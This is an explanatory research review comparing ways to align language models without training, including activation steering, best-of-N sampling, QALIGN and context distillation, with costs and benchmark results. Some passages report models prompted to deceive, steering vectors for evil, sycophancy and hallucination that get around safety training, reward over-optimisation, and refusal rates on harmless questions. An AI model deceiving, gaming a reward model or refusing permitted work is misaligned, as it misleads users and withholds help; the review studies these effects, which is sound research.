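In a demonstration from the same study, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and had it continue a story about an old man in a forest. With CAA applied to every token, the model switched to writing about computer code, but with the classifier it continued the story. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, CAA on every token failed to keep bananas out of the continuation. With the classifier and twice the overall strength, the continuation avoided bananas but was mostly nonsense. Selective steering can preserve a model's performance on unrelated inputs, but the text may still be poor where the steering is active.

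### Steering a model towards honesty

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used token-level steering to make models honest when a malicious system prompt told them to deceive. They trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest replies. This gave them a steering direction v and a boundary m between the two kinds. Let ρ be a token's position along that direction. The study compared three methods:

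- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) acts only on tokens with ρ below m, and moves them all to one fixed position on the honest side.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) acts on the same tokens, but moves each of them by 2α(m − ρ), so those far from the boundary move a long way and those near it move only slightly.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The MASK benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. The other honesty and compassion scores run from 0 to 100 and measure recovery from system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive.

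| Method | Honesty score | MASK honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| StMP | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The method with the highest MASK score, 81.2%, lost 16 points on MMLU, more than uniform steering did. StMP improved honesty less but lost only about 3 points. Its MASK score was close to that of uniform steering, and it lost about a quarter as much MMLU accuracy, so a better method can clearly improve the trade-off. But a trade-off remained under the malicious system prompts, where the methods that restored more honesty or compassion also lost more accuracy.

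The two selective methods differ mainly in how far they move neutral tokens. On Llama, ordinary text such as an MMLU question often fell on or just below the boundary for honesty. Suppose the boundary is at 0, StTP's target is at 10, and a neutral token is at −0.5. StTP moves the token by 10.5, while StMP with α = 1 moves it by 1. StTP's actual target was also extreme, 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest reply. On Qwen3.6-27B, StTP preserved capability with the same kind of honesty steering.

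This loss also makes one of the study's results harder to interpret. In Among Us, a game in which "impostors" must deceive "crewmates" to win, steering the impostors towards honesty with StTP raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95%. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty, because they expected no measurable loss of capability. But the same method had lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors may also have played worse. With StMP, the win rate rose to 80%, which is better evidence that honesty caused the increase.

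Selective steering also helped in longer conversations. Over ten turns of steering toward compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with uniform steering but stayed stable with StMP.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

The broadest comparison so far suggests that better methods have not yet eliminated the trade-off. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It measured how clearly the replies expressed a target concept, and the side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and safety. No activation steering method made the replies express the concept more strongly than the main prompting method did without causing greater side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased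 both the effect on the target and the side effects. Steering often still worked on prompts in other languages, but the side effects were worse.

The concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder features, and many probably had little to do with the user's request, so including them would make a response less relevant. Goyal and Daumé criticise this kind of test, also used in the earlier benchmark AxBench, because it rewards a model for mentioning a concept even where it makes no sense. But prompting was tested with the same concepts, so this doesn't explain why steering did worse.

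Still, the trade-off can't be inherent in changing activations, because prompts also change them. Usama and Chang found that a persona prompt measurably alters about half of a model's layers. When a prompt changes behaviour without lowering accuracy, some set of activation changes must be able to produce that behaviour harmlessly. A prompt's effect differs from token to token and passes through the model's normal processing, whereas simple steering adds the same vector everywhere.

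*Steer Like the LLM* builds on this idea by training a steering method to imitate the changes that a prompt causes, with a separate strength for each position in the text. Yang and colleagues' tests included a version of this method that acts on all layers. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on their normalised measure of side effects. More generally, methods that learned their interventions from data had better trade-offs than those that simply computed a vector.

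Other work tries to remove specific causes of damage. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) examines steering in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The model computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each earlier token, and their product q · k determines how much attention the earlier token gets. Adding αv to the query changes this product to

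(q + αv) · k = q · k + α(v · k)

so steering can shift attention away from the parts of the text that matter for the task. The paper traces the loss of capability from this kind of steering to such shifts. Its method, SKOP, uses projections at right angles to keys, for which v · k is zero, and this improved the trade-off. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* addresses the overlap between features instead. It sets how closely the new activation must match the target direction, and then finds the one that changes other features least.

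Crude methods therefore seem to cause most of the capability loss seen so far, especially the very large losses with Auto Steer and strong uniform steering. A smaller loss may remain where the target behaviour and the task depend on overlapping features. This overlap seems to vary between models, since StTP had different results on Llama and Qwen, so a developer has to measure the loss again for each model and behaviour.

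## What does alignment without training cost to run and maintain?

Prompts and steering vectors add little to the cost of running a model, while decoding-time alignment can multiply it. On one current frontier model, a 2,000-token system prompt costs about $400 per million requests if the provider caches it and $16,000 if not. Choosing the best of eight replies makes the output eight times as expensive. Steering vectors cost more to maintain than to run, because each trait needs its own data and tuning.

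### Prompts and steering vectors

A prompt adds computation in two ways. The model has to process the prompt, and then every new token of the reply has to attend to it, using keys and values that the server holds in memory. Keeping these keys and values cached between requests avoids most of the initial processing, but each new token still has to attend to the prompt.

*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) estimates the memory and computation that prompts and steering vectors use in a typical model with 7 billion parameters. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory for keys and values, and a steering vector takes up about 0.02%. A 400-token prompt adds 0.24% to the computation for each new token, and a steering vector adds 0.00019%. The 0.24% figure is probably too low, because Wu assumed keys and values of only 64 numbers each, about the size of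 one attention head, and a model like this has dozens of heads. Including them all would bring it nearer 1.5%. That is still small, so Wu seems right that efficiency alone is a poor reason to prefer steering to a short prompt.

Steering takes more preparation. Raj's method, for example, involves testing a range of steering strengths on three benchmarks for each behaviour in each model, and a new model needs new vectors because its activations differ. Pan and colleagues count steering among the methods that act during decoding, all of which they rate as unusable with closed models, so a developer who wants to steer usually has to host an open model.

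### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest form of decoding-time alignment is best-of-N sampling, as in the cake example, where a reward model r picks the best of N replies y₁ to y_N to a request x:

y* = argmax r(x, yᵢ)

The model can write the replies in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait much longer than for a single reply. But the developer pays to generate and score all N replies.

More samples can also make the result worse. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a larger set of replies is more likely to include one that scores well because of the reward model's errors. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, compare this with the usual goal of preference training, which is the distribution

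π(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here p is the original model, and β controls how far the reward can shift the output away from it, with a smaller β allowing a larger shift. Best-of-N roughly imitates this distribution with a β that shrinks as N grows. Extra samples therefore give the reward model more influence, including where it is wrong, rather than bringing the output closer to a fixed target.

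### QALIGN

Faria and Smith's own method, QALIGN, fixes β in advance and uses extra computation to approximate that one distribution more closely. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete reply y.
2. The program picks a random position in y, keeps the text before it, and has the model rewrite the rest, which gives a new reply y′.
3. The program accepts y′ with probability min{ 1, exp( (r(x, y′) − r(x, y)) / β ) · |y| / |y′| }, where |y| is the length of y. Otherwise it keeps y.
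4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, it returns the most common answer in the chain. For open-ended text, it returns the reply most similar to the others.

With β at 0.5, for instance, a rewrite of the same length that scores half a point lower has a 37% chance of being accepted. Because the chain sometimes accepts a lower-scoring reply, it doesn't simply move towards replies that the reward model scores too highly.

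Faria and Smith tested QALIGN on Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers also released a reward model and a version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same kind of preference data. The table shows accuracy with 1,024 samples per question. Majority voting picks the most common answer, and the weighted version counts answers with higher rewards more heavily.

| Test | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QALIGN | DPO model, majority vote |
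|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N did worse than a plain vote that ignored the reward model, as we would expect from over-optimisation. But the problem depends on the reward model and the budget. With a reward model built for school mathematics, best-of-N did better than QALIGN for a while before its error rate began to rise.

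QALIGN beat the DPO model by 1.5 points on average, but most of that lead comes from TruthfulQA, and the DPO model was slightly ahead on three of the five tests. The DPO model also had the lower error rate at small budgets, and QALIGN overtook it only with heavy sampling.

The comparison leaves out the computation used for DPO training, which was about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. QALIGN would use as much after about 2,100 questions. It rewrites half a reply at each step on average, so with replies of 500 tokens, 1,024 steps produce about 256,000 tokens. Generating and scoring them with two 8-billion-parameter models takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per question.

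QALIGN at full budget is also slow, because each step has to wait for the one before. At 100 tokens per second, a single chain of this length would take about 43 minutes. The method therefore makes sense for a few difficult questions that don't need a quick answer, or for a model that the developer can't train, but it makes little sense for a chatbot.

### Intervening at a few tokens

Other methods guide the model during the reply instead of scoring finished replies. A value model is trained to predict the eventual reward from a partial reply. It scores the most likely next tokens, and the program raises the probability of those with higher scores. With ten candidate tokens and a value model as large as the language model, this requires about ten extra model passes for every token generated.

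*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this work is unnecessary. Its method, SIA, calls the value model only where the language model is unsure of the next token, as measured by the entropy of its predictions. Guiding about 20% of the tokens was usually enough to match best-of-8. Scoring ten candidates at a fifth of the positions adds an average of about two passes per token, whereas best-of-8 generates eight full replies. The best results came from guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens, and guiding more sometimes made the replies worse.

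SIA also reduces the number of samples that best-of-N needs. For Qwen3-4B, adding SIA to best-of-N cut the sampling time from 85 seconds to 9 at the same quality. Memory use rose from 8.6 to 19.7 gigabytes because the value model also has to be loaded. These results don't show whether SIA affects general capability, because most of the quality scores came from another reward model and the tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

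A small draft model can also save time. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) had a small model propose several versions of each reasoning step. The large model wrote its own version only when the chosen proposal scored too low. This cut total time by up to 28% compared with sampling every step from the large model. The reward model accounted for much of the remaining time.

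All these methods keep the language model's weights fixed, but somebody has to train the reward or value model, so "without training" is slightly misleading. SIA's value models each took a few hours to train on one GPU, with about 117,000 example replies.

### Overhead and generalisation across methods

Pan and colleagues list three general weaknesses of training-free alignment. Some methods that alter activations harm general capability, as the tests of steering showed. Nearly all methods add delay by lengthening the prompt, adjusting each token or checking the finished reply, and the survey rates none of them as efficient in real time. Because these methods can't learn from large sets of alignment data, they may also fail on unfamiliar or harder cases.

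The survey's own experiment supports the last point mainly for prompts. It applied several methods to Llama-2-7b-chat and measured how many of 500 adversarial attacks the model resisted and how many of 753 harmless questions it refused.

| Method | Attacks resisted | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 5.1% |
| URIAL (prompt) | 66.6% | 15.9% |
| SCANS (activation steering) | 97.8% | 0.8% |
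| RA-LLM (checking and filtering) | 98.0% | 36.1% |
| SafeDecoding (classed as fine-tuning) | 94.6% | 54.4% |

Pan and colleagues say URIAL did worse because it has only three examples, which didn't prepare the model for disguised requests. But SCANS resisted more attacks than the fine-tuned method and refused far fewer harmless questions, so not every training-free method generalises poorly. These results come from one older model that already had safety training, and a keyword search identified the refusals, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

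### A worked example

Suppose a developer handles a million requests in a month. Each has a 2,000-token system prompt, a 500-token user message and a 500-token reply. The system prompts alone total two billion tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listing gives $10, $50 and $1 for the same three categories. OpenAI charges $2, $10 and $0.20 for GPT-6 Sol.

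OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list puts fine-tuning for GPT-4.1, an older model, at $25 per million training tokens. Using the tuned model then costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Training on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with each example used three times, takes 15 million tokens and costs $375. This example assumes that the training completely replaces the system prompt.

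| Set-up | System prompt or training | User input and replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | $16,000 | $24,000 | $40,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, cached | $400 | $24,000 | $24,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no caching | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, cached | $2,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no caching | $4,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol, cached | $400 | $6,000 | $6,400 |
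| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, no system prompt | $375 | $7,500 | $7,875 |

The cached figures leave out the charge for storing the prompt. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. Storing this prompt for five minutes on Fable 5.2 costs two cents, so storing it again every five minutes for 30 days would add about $173. Five-minute caching saves nothing if requests arrive more than five minutes apart, because Anthropic then charges the higher storage price for each one.

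Fine-tuning is cheap here, but GPT-6 Sol with a cached prompt costs less in total than the tuned GPT-4.1 because its price per token is lower. If the developer had to use the tuned GPT-4.1 in either case, leaving out the prompt would save $1,500 at the cached rate of $0.75 per million tokens, and the training would pay for itself after 250,000 requests. These figures exclude the work of producing 5,000 good examples, which could easily cost more than the training.

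Decoding-time alignment is much more expensive than either. Best-of-8 on GPT-6 Sol would raise the cost of the replies from $5,000 to $40,000, not counting the cost of scoring them.

Prompts are also easier to maintain than fine-tuned models. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users and will keep existing tuned models available only until it retires their base models. A developer can move a prompt to a newer model in minutes, but needs to test its effects again.

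### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present, so the developer no longer has to send it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains that the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher is given the prompt and answers questions, and the student learns to give the same answers from the questions alone. The developer needs questions but no hand-written replies, which removes much of the data cost in the example above.

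In this form, the student learns only from text that the teacher wrote. When it later writes its own text, it may make a mistake that the teacher would not have made, and it has had no practice in continuing from there. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the student writes the replies during training, without the prompt. The teacher, with the prompt, then assigns a probability to each token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a low probability.

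A perfect copy would keep the prompt's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and the developer could no longer remove those weaknesses by deleting a line of text. In practice, copies are incomplete. PRISM, the persona method described earlier, is a selective kind of context distillation, and it kept at most about half of the persona's effect on refusals. A distilled model may also receive its original prompt again after deployment, and *When Context Returns* (2026) studies how to make distillation robust to this.

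Distillation is also less flexible. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that every new context needs its own training run, which is too slow for interactive use, and proposes a single learned mapping to replace these runs. Until such methods are reliable, distillation suits long prompts that rarely change. At Fable 5.2's cached price, the 2,000-token prompt costs $0.0004 per request, so a distillation run would have to cost less than $400 to pay for itself within a million requests, and the developer would have to pay for another run whenever the wording changed.

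## Which behaviours does a prompt control better than activation steering, and which worse?

Prompts control exact wording, and roles that draw on knowledge, better than activation steering does. Steering can match or slightly beat prompts on broad dispositions such as personality traits, but it often makes the output less coherent. Steering also seems to depend much more than prompting on how abstract the target is. However, prompting a model to change one attribute of a text tends to change others as well. Most of the comparisons use instruction-tuned open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

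### How AxBench scores the methods

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and took 500 concepts per layer from a public list of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, the model answered ten general requests. To test prompting, they had another language model turn the concept's description into an instruction, which they put before each request. If a method had an adjustable strength, they used half of the requests to choose the strength and the other half to test the method at that strength.

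A judge model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), relating to the request (I) and fluency (F). The total is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any of them is 0:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply with three ratings of 2 gets a total of 2. If the concept rating drops to 1, the total is 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If it drops to 0, the total is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33. A reply that is full of the concept but ignores the request also gets 0, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept in at the expense of the other two ratings.

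| Method | How it works | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Adds a written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small module that edits activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one steering direction from examples | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between two mean activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
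| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of one feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting and the best fine-tuning method performed equally well on the smaller model. Prompting did far better on the larger one, because that model followed the prompts much better while the steering methods did not improve with size. Two models from one family are weak evidence about frontier models, but the trend suggests that prompting would have a larger advantage on them.

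Even the winning average, 0.894, is not very high. A method would get that score if about 45% of its replies were perfect and the rest failed completely on one of the ratings.

The steering methods did badly even though the activations contained the concepts. In a separate test of detecting concepts in a text, DiffMean scored 0.942 and a prompted judge model 0.929, where guessing scores 0.5. A direction that detects a concept well may still produce it poorly when used for steering.

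### Replies to AxBench

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that Wu and colleagues chose the wrong sparse autoencoder features. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes next. One feature in an early layer responded strongly to the word "primary". When they amplified it, the model eventually wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a later feature associated with hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

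To find useful features, they amplify each one while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then look at the tokens associated with the feature and take the one that the model now ranks highest. If p is that token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) · p

The feature's output score is the increase in P over the unsteered model. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench result for the 9B model from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. The unfiltered results were well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported, so part of the improvement over their figures comes from differences in set-up. Filtering also removes the rejected features' concepts from the test, which probably makes it easier. Prompting scored about 1.07 on the full set,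 still about twice as high.

Inaccurate feature labels may also have lowered steering's scores. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, got that label. With the best-matched labels, steering came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several of the sites. Prompting also improved, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and stayed ahead overall. On the concept rating alone, however, most of the gap between prompting and steering disappeared. Steering with a well-chosen feature therefore seems able to produce the concept, but it still can't do so while answering the request fluently.

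Only a steering method that learns from prompting has clearly outscored prompting on this benchmark. The all-layer version of the method in *Steer Like the LLM* scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. It scored higher because its replies expressed the concept more strongly, though on the 2B model they also became noticeably less relevant. When Yang and colleagues tested the same method on 50 concepts with the 2B model, it raised the concept rating by 1.31 points and lowered relevance by 0.48. A prompt written by another model raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by only 0.11. A fixed template with the concept's name filled in did worse than that prompt on both measures, raising the concept rating by 0.77 and lowering relevance by 0.30. Some of prompting's strength in these comparisons therefore comes from careful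 wording.

Every concept in AxBench comes with a verbal label, and the prompt writer, the generator of training examples and the judge all work from that label. If the label misses part of the intended behaviour, the scores won't show it, and better features can't remove this limitation. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are biased towards concepts tied to particular tokens and miss more abstract ones. The benchmark is good evidence that prompts are better than steering at making a model mention a named thing, but it can't show how well they work for abstract targets, let alone unnamed ones.

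### From broad aims to exact words

A more recent benchmark, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), deliberately varies how abstract its targets are. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight targets at each of three levels in every domain. The first level gives only a broad aim, such as expressing autonomy. The second specifies a manner, such as presenting decisions as one's own choice. The third requires exact wording, such as using the term "self-authored". A judge model rated concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the total was again a harmonic mean.

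The table averages these totals over the three domains and three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). RePS is a steering vector trained on pairs of replies, one with the target behaviour and one without.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

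Prompting did about equally well at every level. Steering matched it on broad aims, fell slightly behind on manner and mostly failed on exact wording. That failure makes sense because an expression like "(i.e.," has to appear at a suitable point in a sentence, and simple steering pushes in the same direction at every token. A prompt, by contrast, can contain the exact words the judge checks for.

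On broad aims, steering produced the target more strongly than prompting did. On the concept rating alone, RePS averaged 2.97 and prompting 2.57, and the gap was larger for personality, at 2.92 to 2.35. RePS lost this advantage in the total score because its replies were less relevant or less fluent. Prompting's lead on AxBench may therefore be largely due to the kind of concept the benchmark tests.

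### Traits, identities and formats

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours fell into five categories, ordered from concrete to abstract or complex: formatting habits, archetypes such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, and public figures such as Marie Curie. Bas and Novak built each steering vector from five prompts that elicit the behaviour and five that elicit its opposite or a neutral reply, and compared steering with a one-line prompt of the form "You are …". A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the behaviour.

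| Category | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

For formatting, steering could make the model use double spacing but often did worse than the prompt at making it write in capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering shifts a model's dispositions but doesn't supply knowledge. A vector can make the model sound more anxious or agreeable, but a convincing imitation of Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work, which the vector doesn't bring into the reply. This is plausible, and it also explains why steering did so poorly on the archetypes, many of which have their own vocabulary and favourite topics.

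Steering had a small lead on personality traits, but its output was much less coherent and relevant. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, one of which was a GPT-4 model. These averages cover all trials, at steering strengths from 1 to 20, so they may include settings that no developer would choose. But a three-point lead is too small to make up for even a much milder loss of coherence.

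The study is also inconsistent about which categories respond best to steering. In its tests of steering strength, archetypes and formatting reach the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peak lower and decline sooner. In its comparison with prompting, personality traits score highest and archetypes score more than twenty points lower. The first results are peaks and the second are averages, but a category that peaks low and declines early should not also have the highest average. The large deficit on public figures is a safer finding because it appears in both sets of results.

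*Steer Like the LLM* compares steering and prompting at equal coherence, so it offers a check on the results for misaligned behaviours. On Llama-3.1-8B, it tested vectors made much like Bas and Novak's for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. At the coherence that prompting achieved, these vectors scored 30.2 for expressing the traits, while the prompts scored 95.7. Bas and Novak's near tie therefore probably depended on accepting less coherent text, and perhaps on their very short prompts. The steering method trained to imitate prompting in every layer scored 96.4. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 83.9 and prompting scored 71.6, which is the clearest case in these studies of steering beating prompts on a trait without losing coherence.

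The same study tested twelve types of formatting instruction on four models. A constant vector in one layer, trained to reproduce prompted replies, satisfied the instructions 11% to 19% of the time, little better than no steering. Prompts satisfied them 62% to 86% of the time, and the best kind of steering was mostly close to that or below it. Five of the twelve types needed a detail such as the number of sections, which a single steering direction can't specify. Without those five, steering in every layer beat prompting on three of the four models.

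Prompting and steering also worked well together. Adding a learned single-layer intervention to the prompt raised accuracy to between 83% and 93%, but lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points. For formats, it seems sensible for developers who can alter activations to put the details in the prompt and use steering to reinforce the prompt.

### Cognitive levels and route planning

Some abstract targets are also hard for steering. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small model, to give feedback on programming exercises, then steered the kind of thinking in that feedback. Their targets were the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create.

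Their method steers the attention queries. It encodes the activations of example replies with a sparse autoencoder, averages them for each level, and then moves the encoding of a new reply step by step towards the target level's average. This method did best of those tested, but its feedback matched the target only 25.4% of the time according to one judge model and 27.1% according to another. Choosing among the six levels at random would give about 17%. The unsteered model already tended to produce "evaluate" feedback, and steering towards that level succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with 8% to 11% for "apply". One variant reached more than 80% on "evaluate" because it turned almost everything into evaluation.

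The main comparison on Bloom's levels doesn't test a prompt, so it doesn't show whether an instruction such as "only restate the relevant facts" would have done better. The study did compare steering with prompting on another task, planning a route through a small grid. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B found the safest route, the one that touches the fewest walls, 3.7% of the time and the shortest route 29.3% of the time. Steering raised these figures to 15.2% and 55.5%. The model also made fewer illegal moves with steering. Prompting may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had fine-tuned the models on the task in a fixed format with at most 512 tokens of context, which leaves little room for examples.

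### Does abstraction make a target resist prompts?

The evidence suggests that a behaviour's abstraction doesn't predict how well prompting controls it, at least when the target has a name. In Xu and colleagues' tests, prompting was only slightly weaker on broad aims than on exact wording. In Bas and Novak's study, prompting scored between 87.9 and 89.1 for archetypes, personality traits and public figures, which lie far apart in the study's ordering. Abstraction predicts the success of steering better, but the relationship isn't simple, since steering did well on personality and badly on both exact wording and public figures.

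Prompting's score dropped to 69.4 for misaligned behaviours, probably because of post-training rather than abstraction. Developers train assistants not to deceive or invent facts, so a prompt that demands such behaviour works against that training. Steering may get around some of this resistance. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination. But it was worse than prompting at producing psychopathic traits in Llama.

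All these targets, even the abstract ones, began as descriptions, and the judges scored replies against those descriptions. The steering vectors came from prompts or from examples that a language model wrote to fit a description. None of the studies tested an objective that is hard to describe by comparing the best available prompt with a vector made from examples that people had recognised as good. The results therefore provide little evidence about such objectives, where steering from examples might have an advantage.

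### Side effects of prompts

A prompt may also change things that nobody asked it to change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this by asking models to rewrite texts. They scored four attributes with fixed formulas: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each attribute runs from 0 to 1, so a text is a point in a four-dimensional space. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the requested result and ẑ the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance between the last two:

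error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

The researchers split the error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance the text moved.

Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read by 0.4 and otherwise unchanged. The model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which is fairly good. Orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which means that most of the change was in formality, which the user wanted to keep the same.

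Each of the 2,048 requests in the main test asked for changes to three of the four attributes, in terms such as "slightly more formal" or "much shorter". Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking a result at random. Larger models were better at changing the text by the right amount, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. But they had almost as many side effects as smaller models, and even Llama-3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed similar trends.

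That figure somewhat overstates the changes to attributes that the user hadn't mentioned, because it also includes some of the error in attributes the user did mention. If a user asks for equal increases in difficulty and formality and gets only the first, part of the error is at right angles to the request. A narrower test gives clearer evidence of side effects. When a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, and Llama-3.3-70B made the text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal too. It also had a higher steering error when asked to move the two in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal, than when asked to move them in the same direction (0.535 compared with 0.404). Difficulty and formality often go together in ordinary writing, but a rewrite can in principle change one without the other, because the difficulty formula uses the length of words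 and sentences and the formality formula uses the parts of speech.

Better prompts brought the amount of change closer to what was requested, but side effects on other attributes remained severe under every wording. Llama-3.1-8B's miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt added specific advice on how to change each attribute and dropped the instruction to leave everything else alone. The side effects are a problem for alignment by prompting even when the objective is easy to name, because a developer who asks for one quality usually wants many others to stay the same and can't list them all.

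Llama-3.1-8B could produce better rewrites than it usually did, but rarely produced them. The best of four replies had a lower error (0.404) than a single reply from GPT-4.1 (0.429). The best reply was chosen using the steering error itself, which is possible only when a formula can score every attribute that matters. Reinforcement learning with the same error as a penalty worked better. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's average error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 replies from the original model. Nearly all of the gain came from changing the requested attribute by the right amount. Average orthogonality, which measures side effects, went from 0.147 to 0.160, but the original model's score looked better than it should have because the model returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases. The trained model no longer did this.

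## Which objectives are hard to put into words, and how has that been measured?

One large study compared seven fields and found that objectives were hardest to put into words in fiction and academic peer review. Stated criteria and programmed checks captured only 57% of the preference that a model could learn from readers' votes on short stories, but 85% or more overall in code, mathematics, journalism and law. The study measured how well models predict people's choices, so it is only indirect evidence of what a prompt can make a model produce. Many prompts also fail simply because their writers leave out things they could easily have said.

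### Unsaid and unsayable objectives

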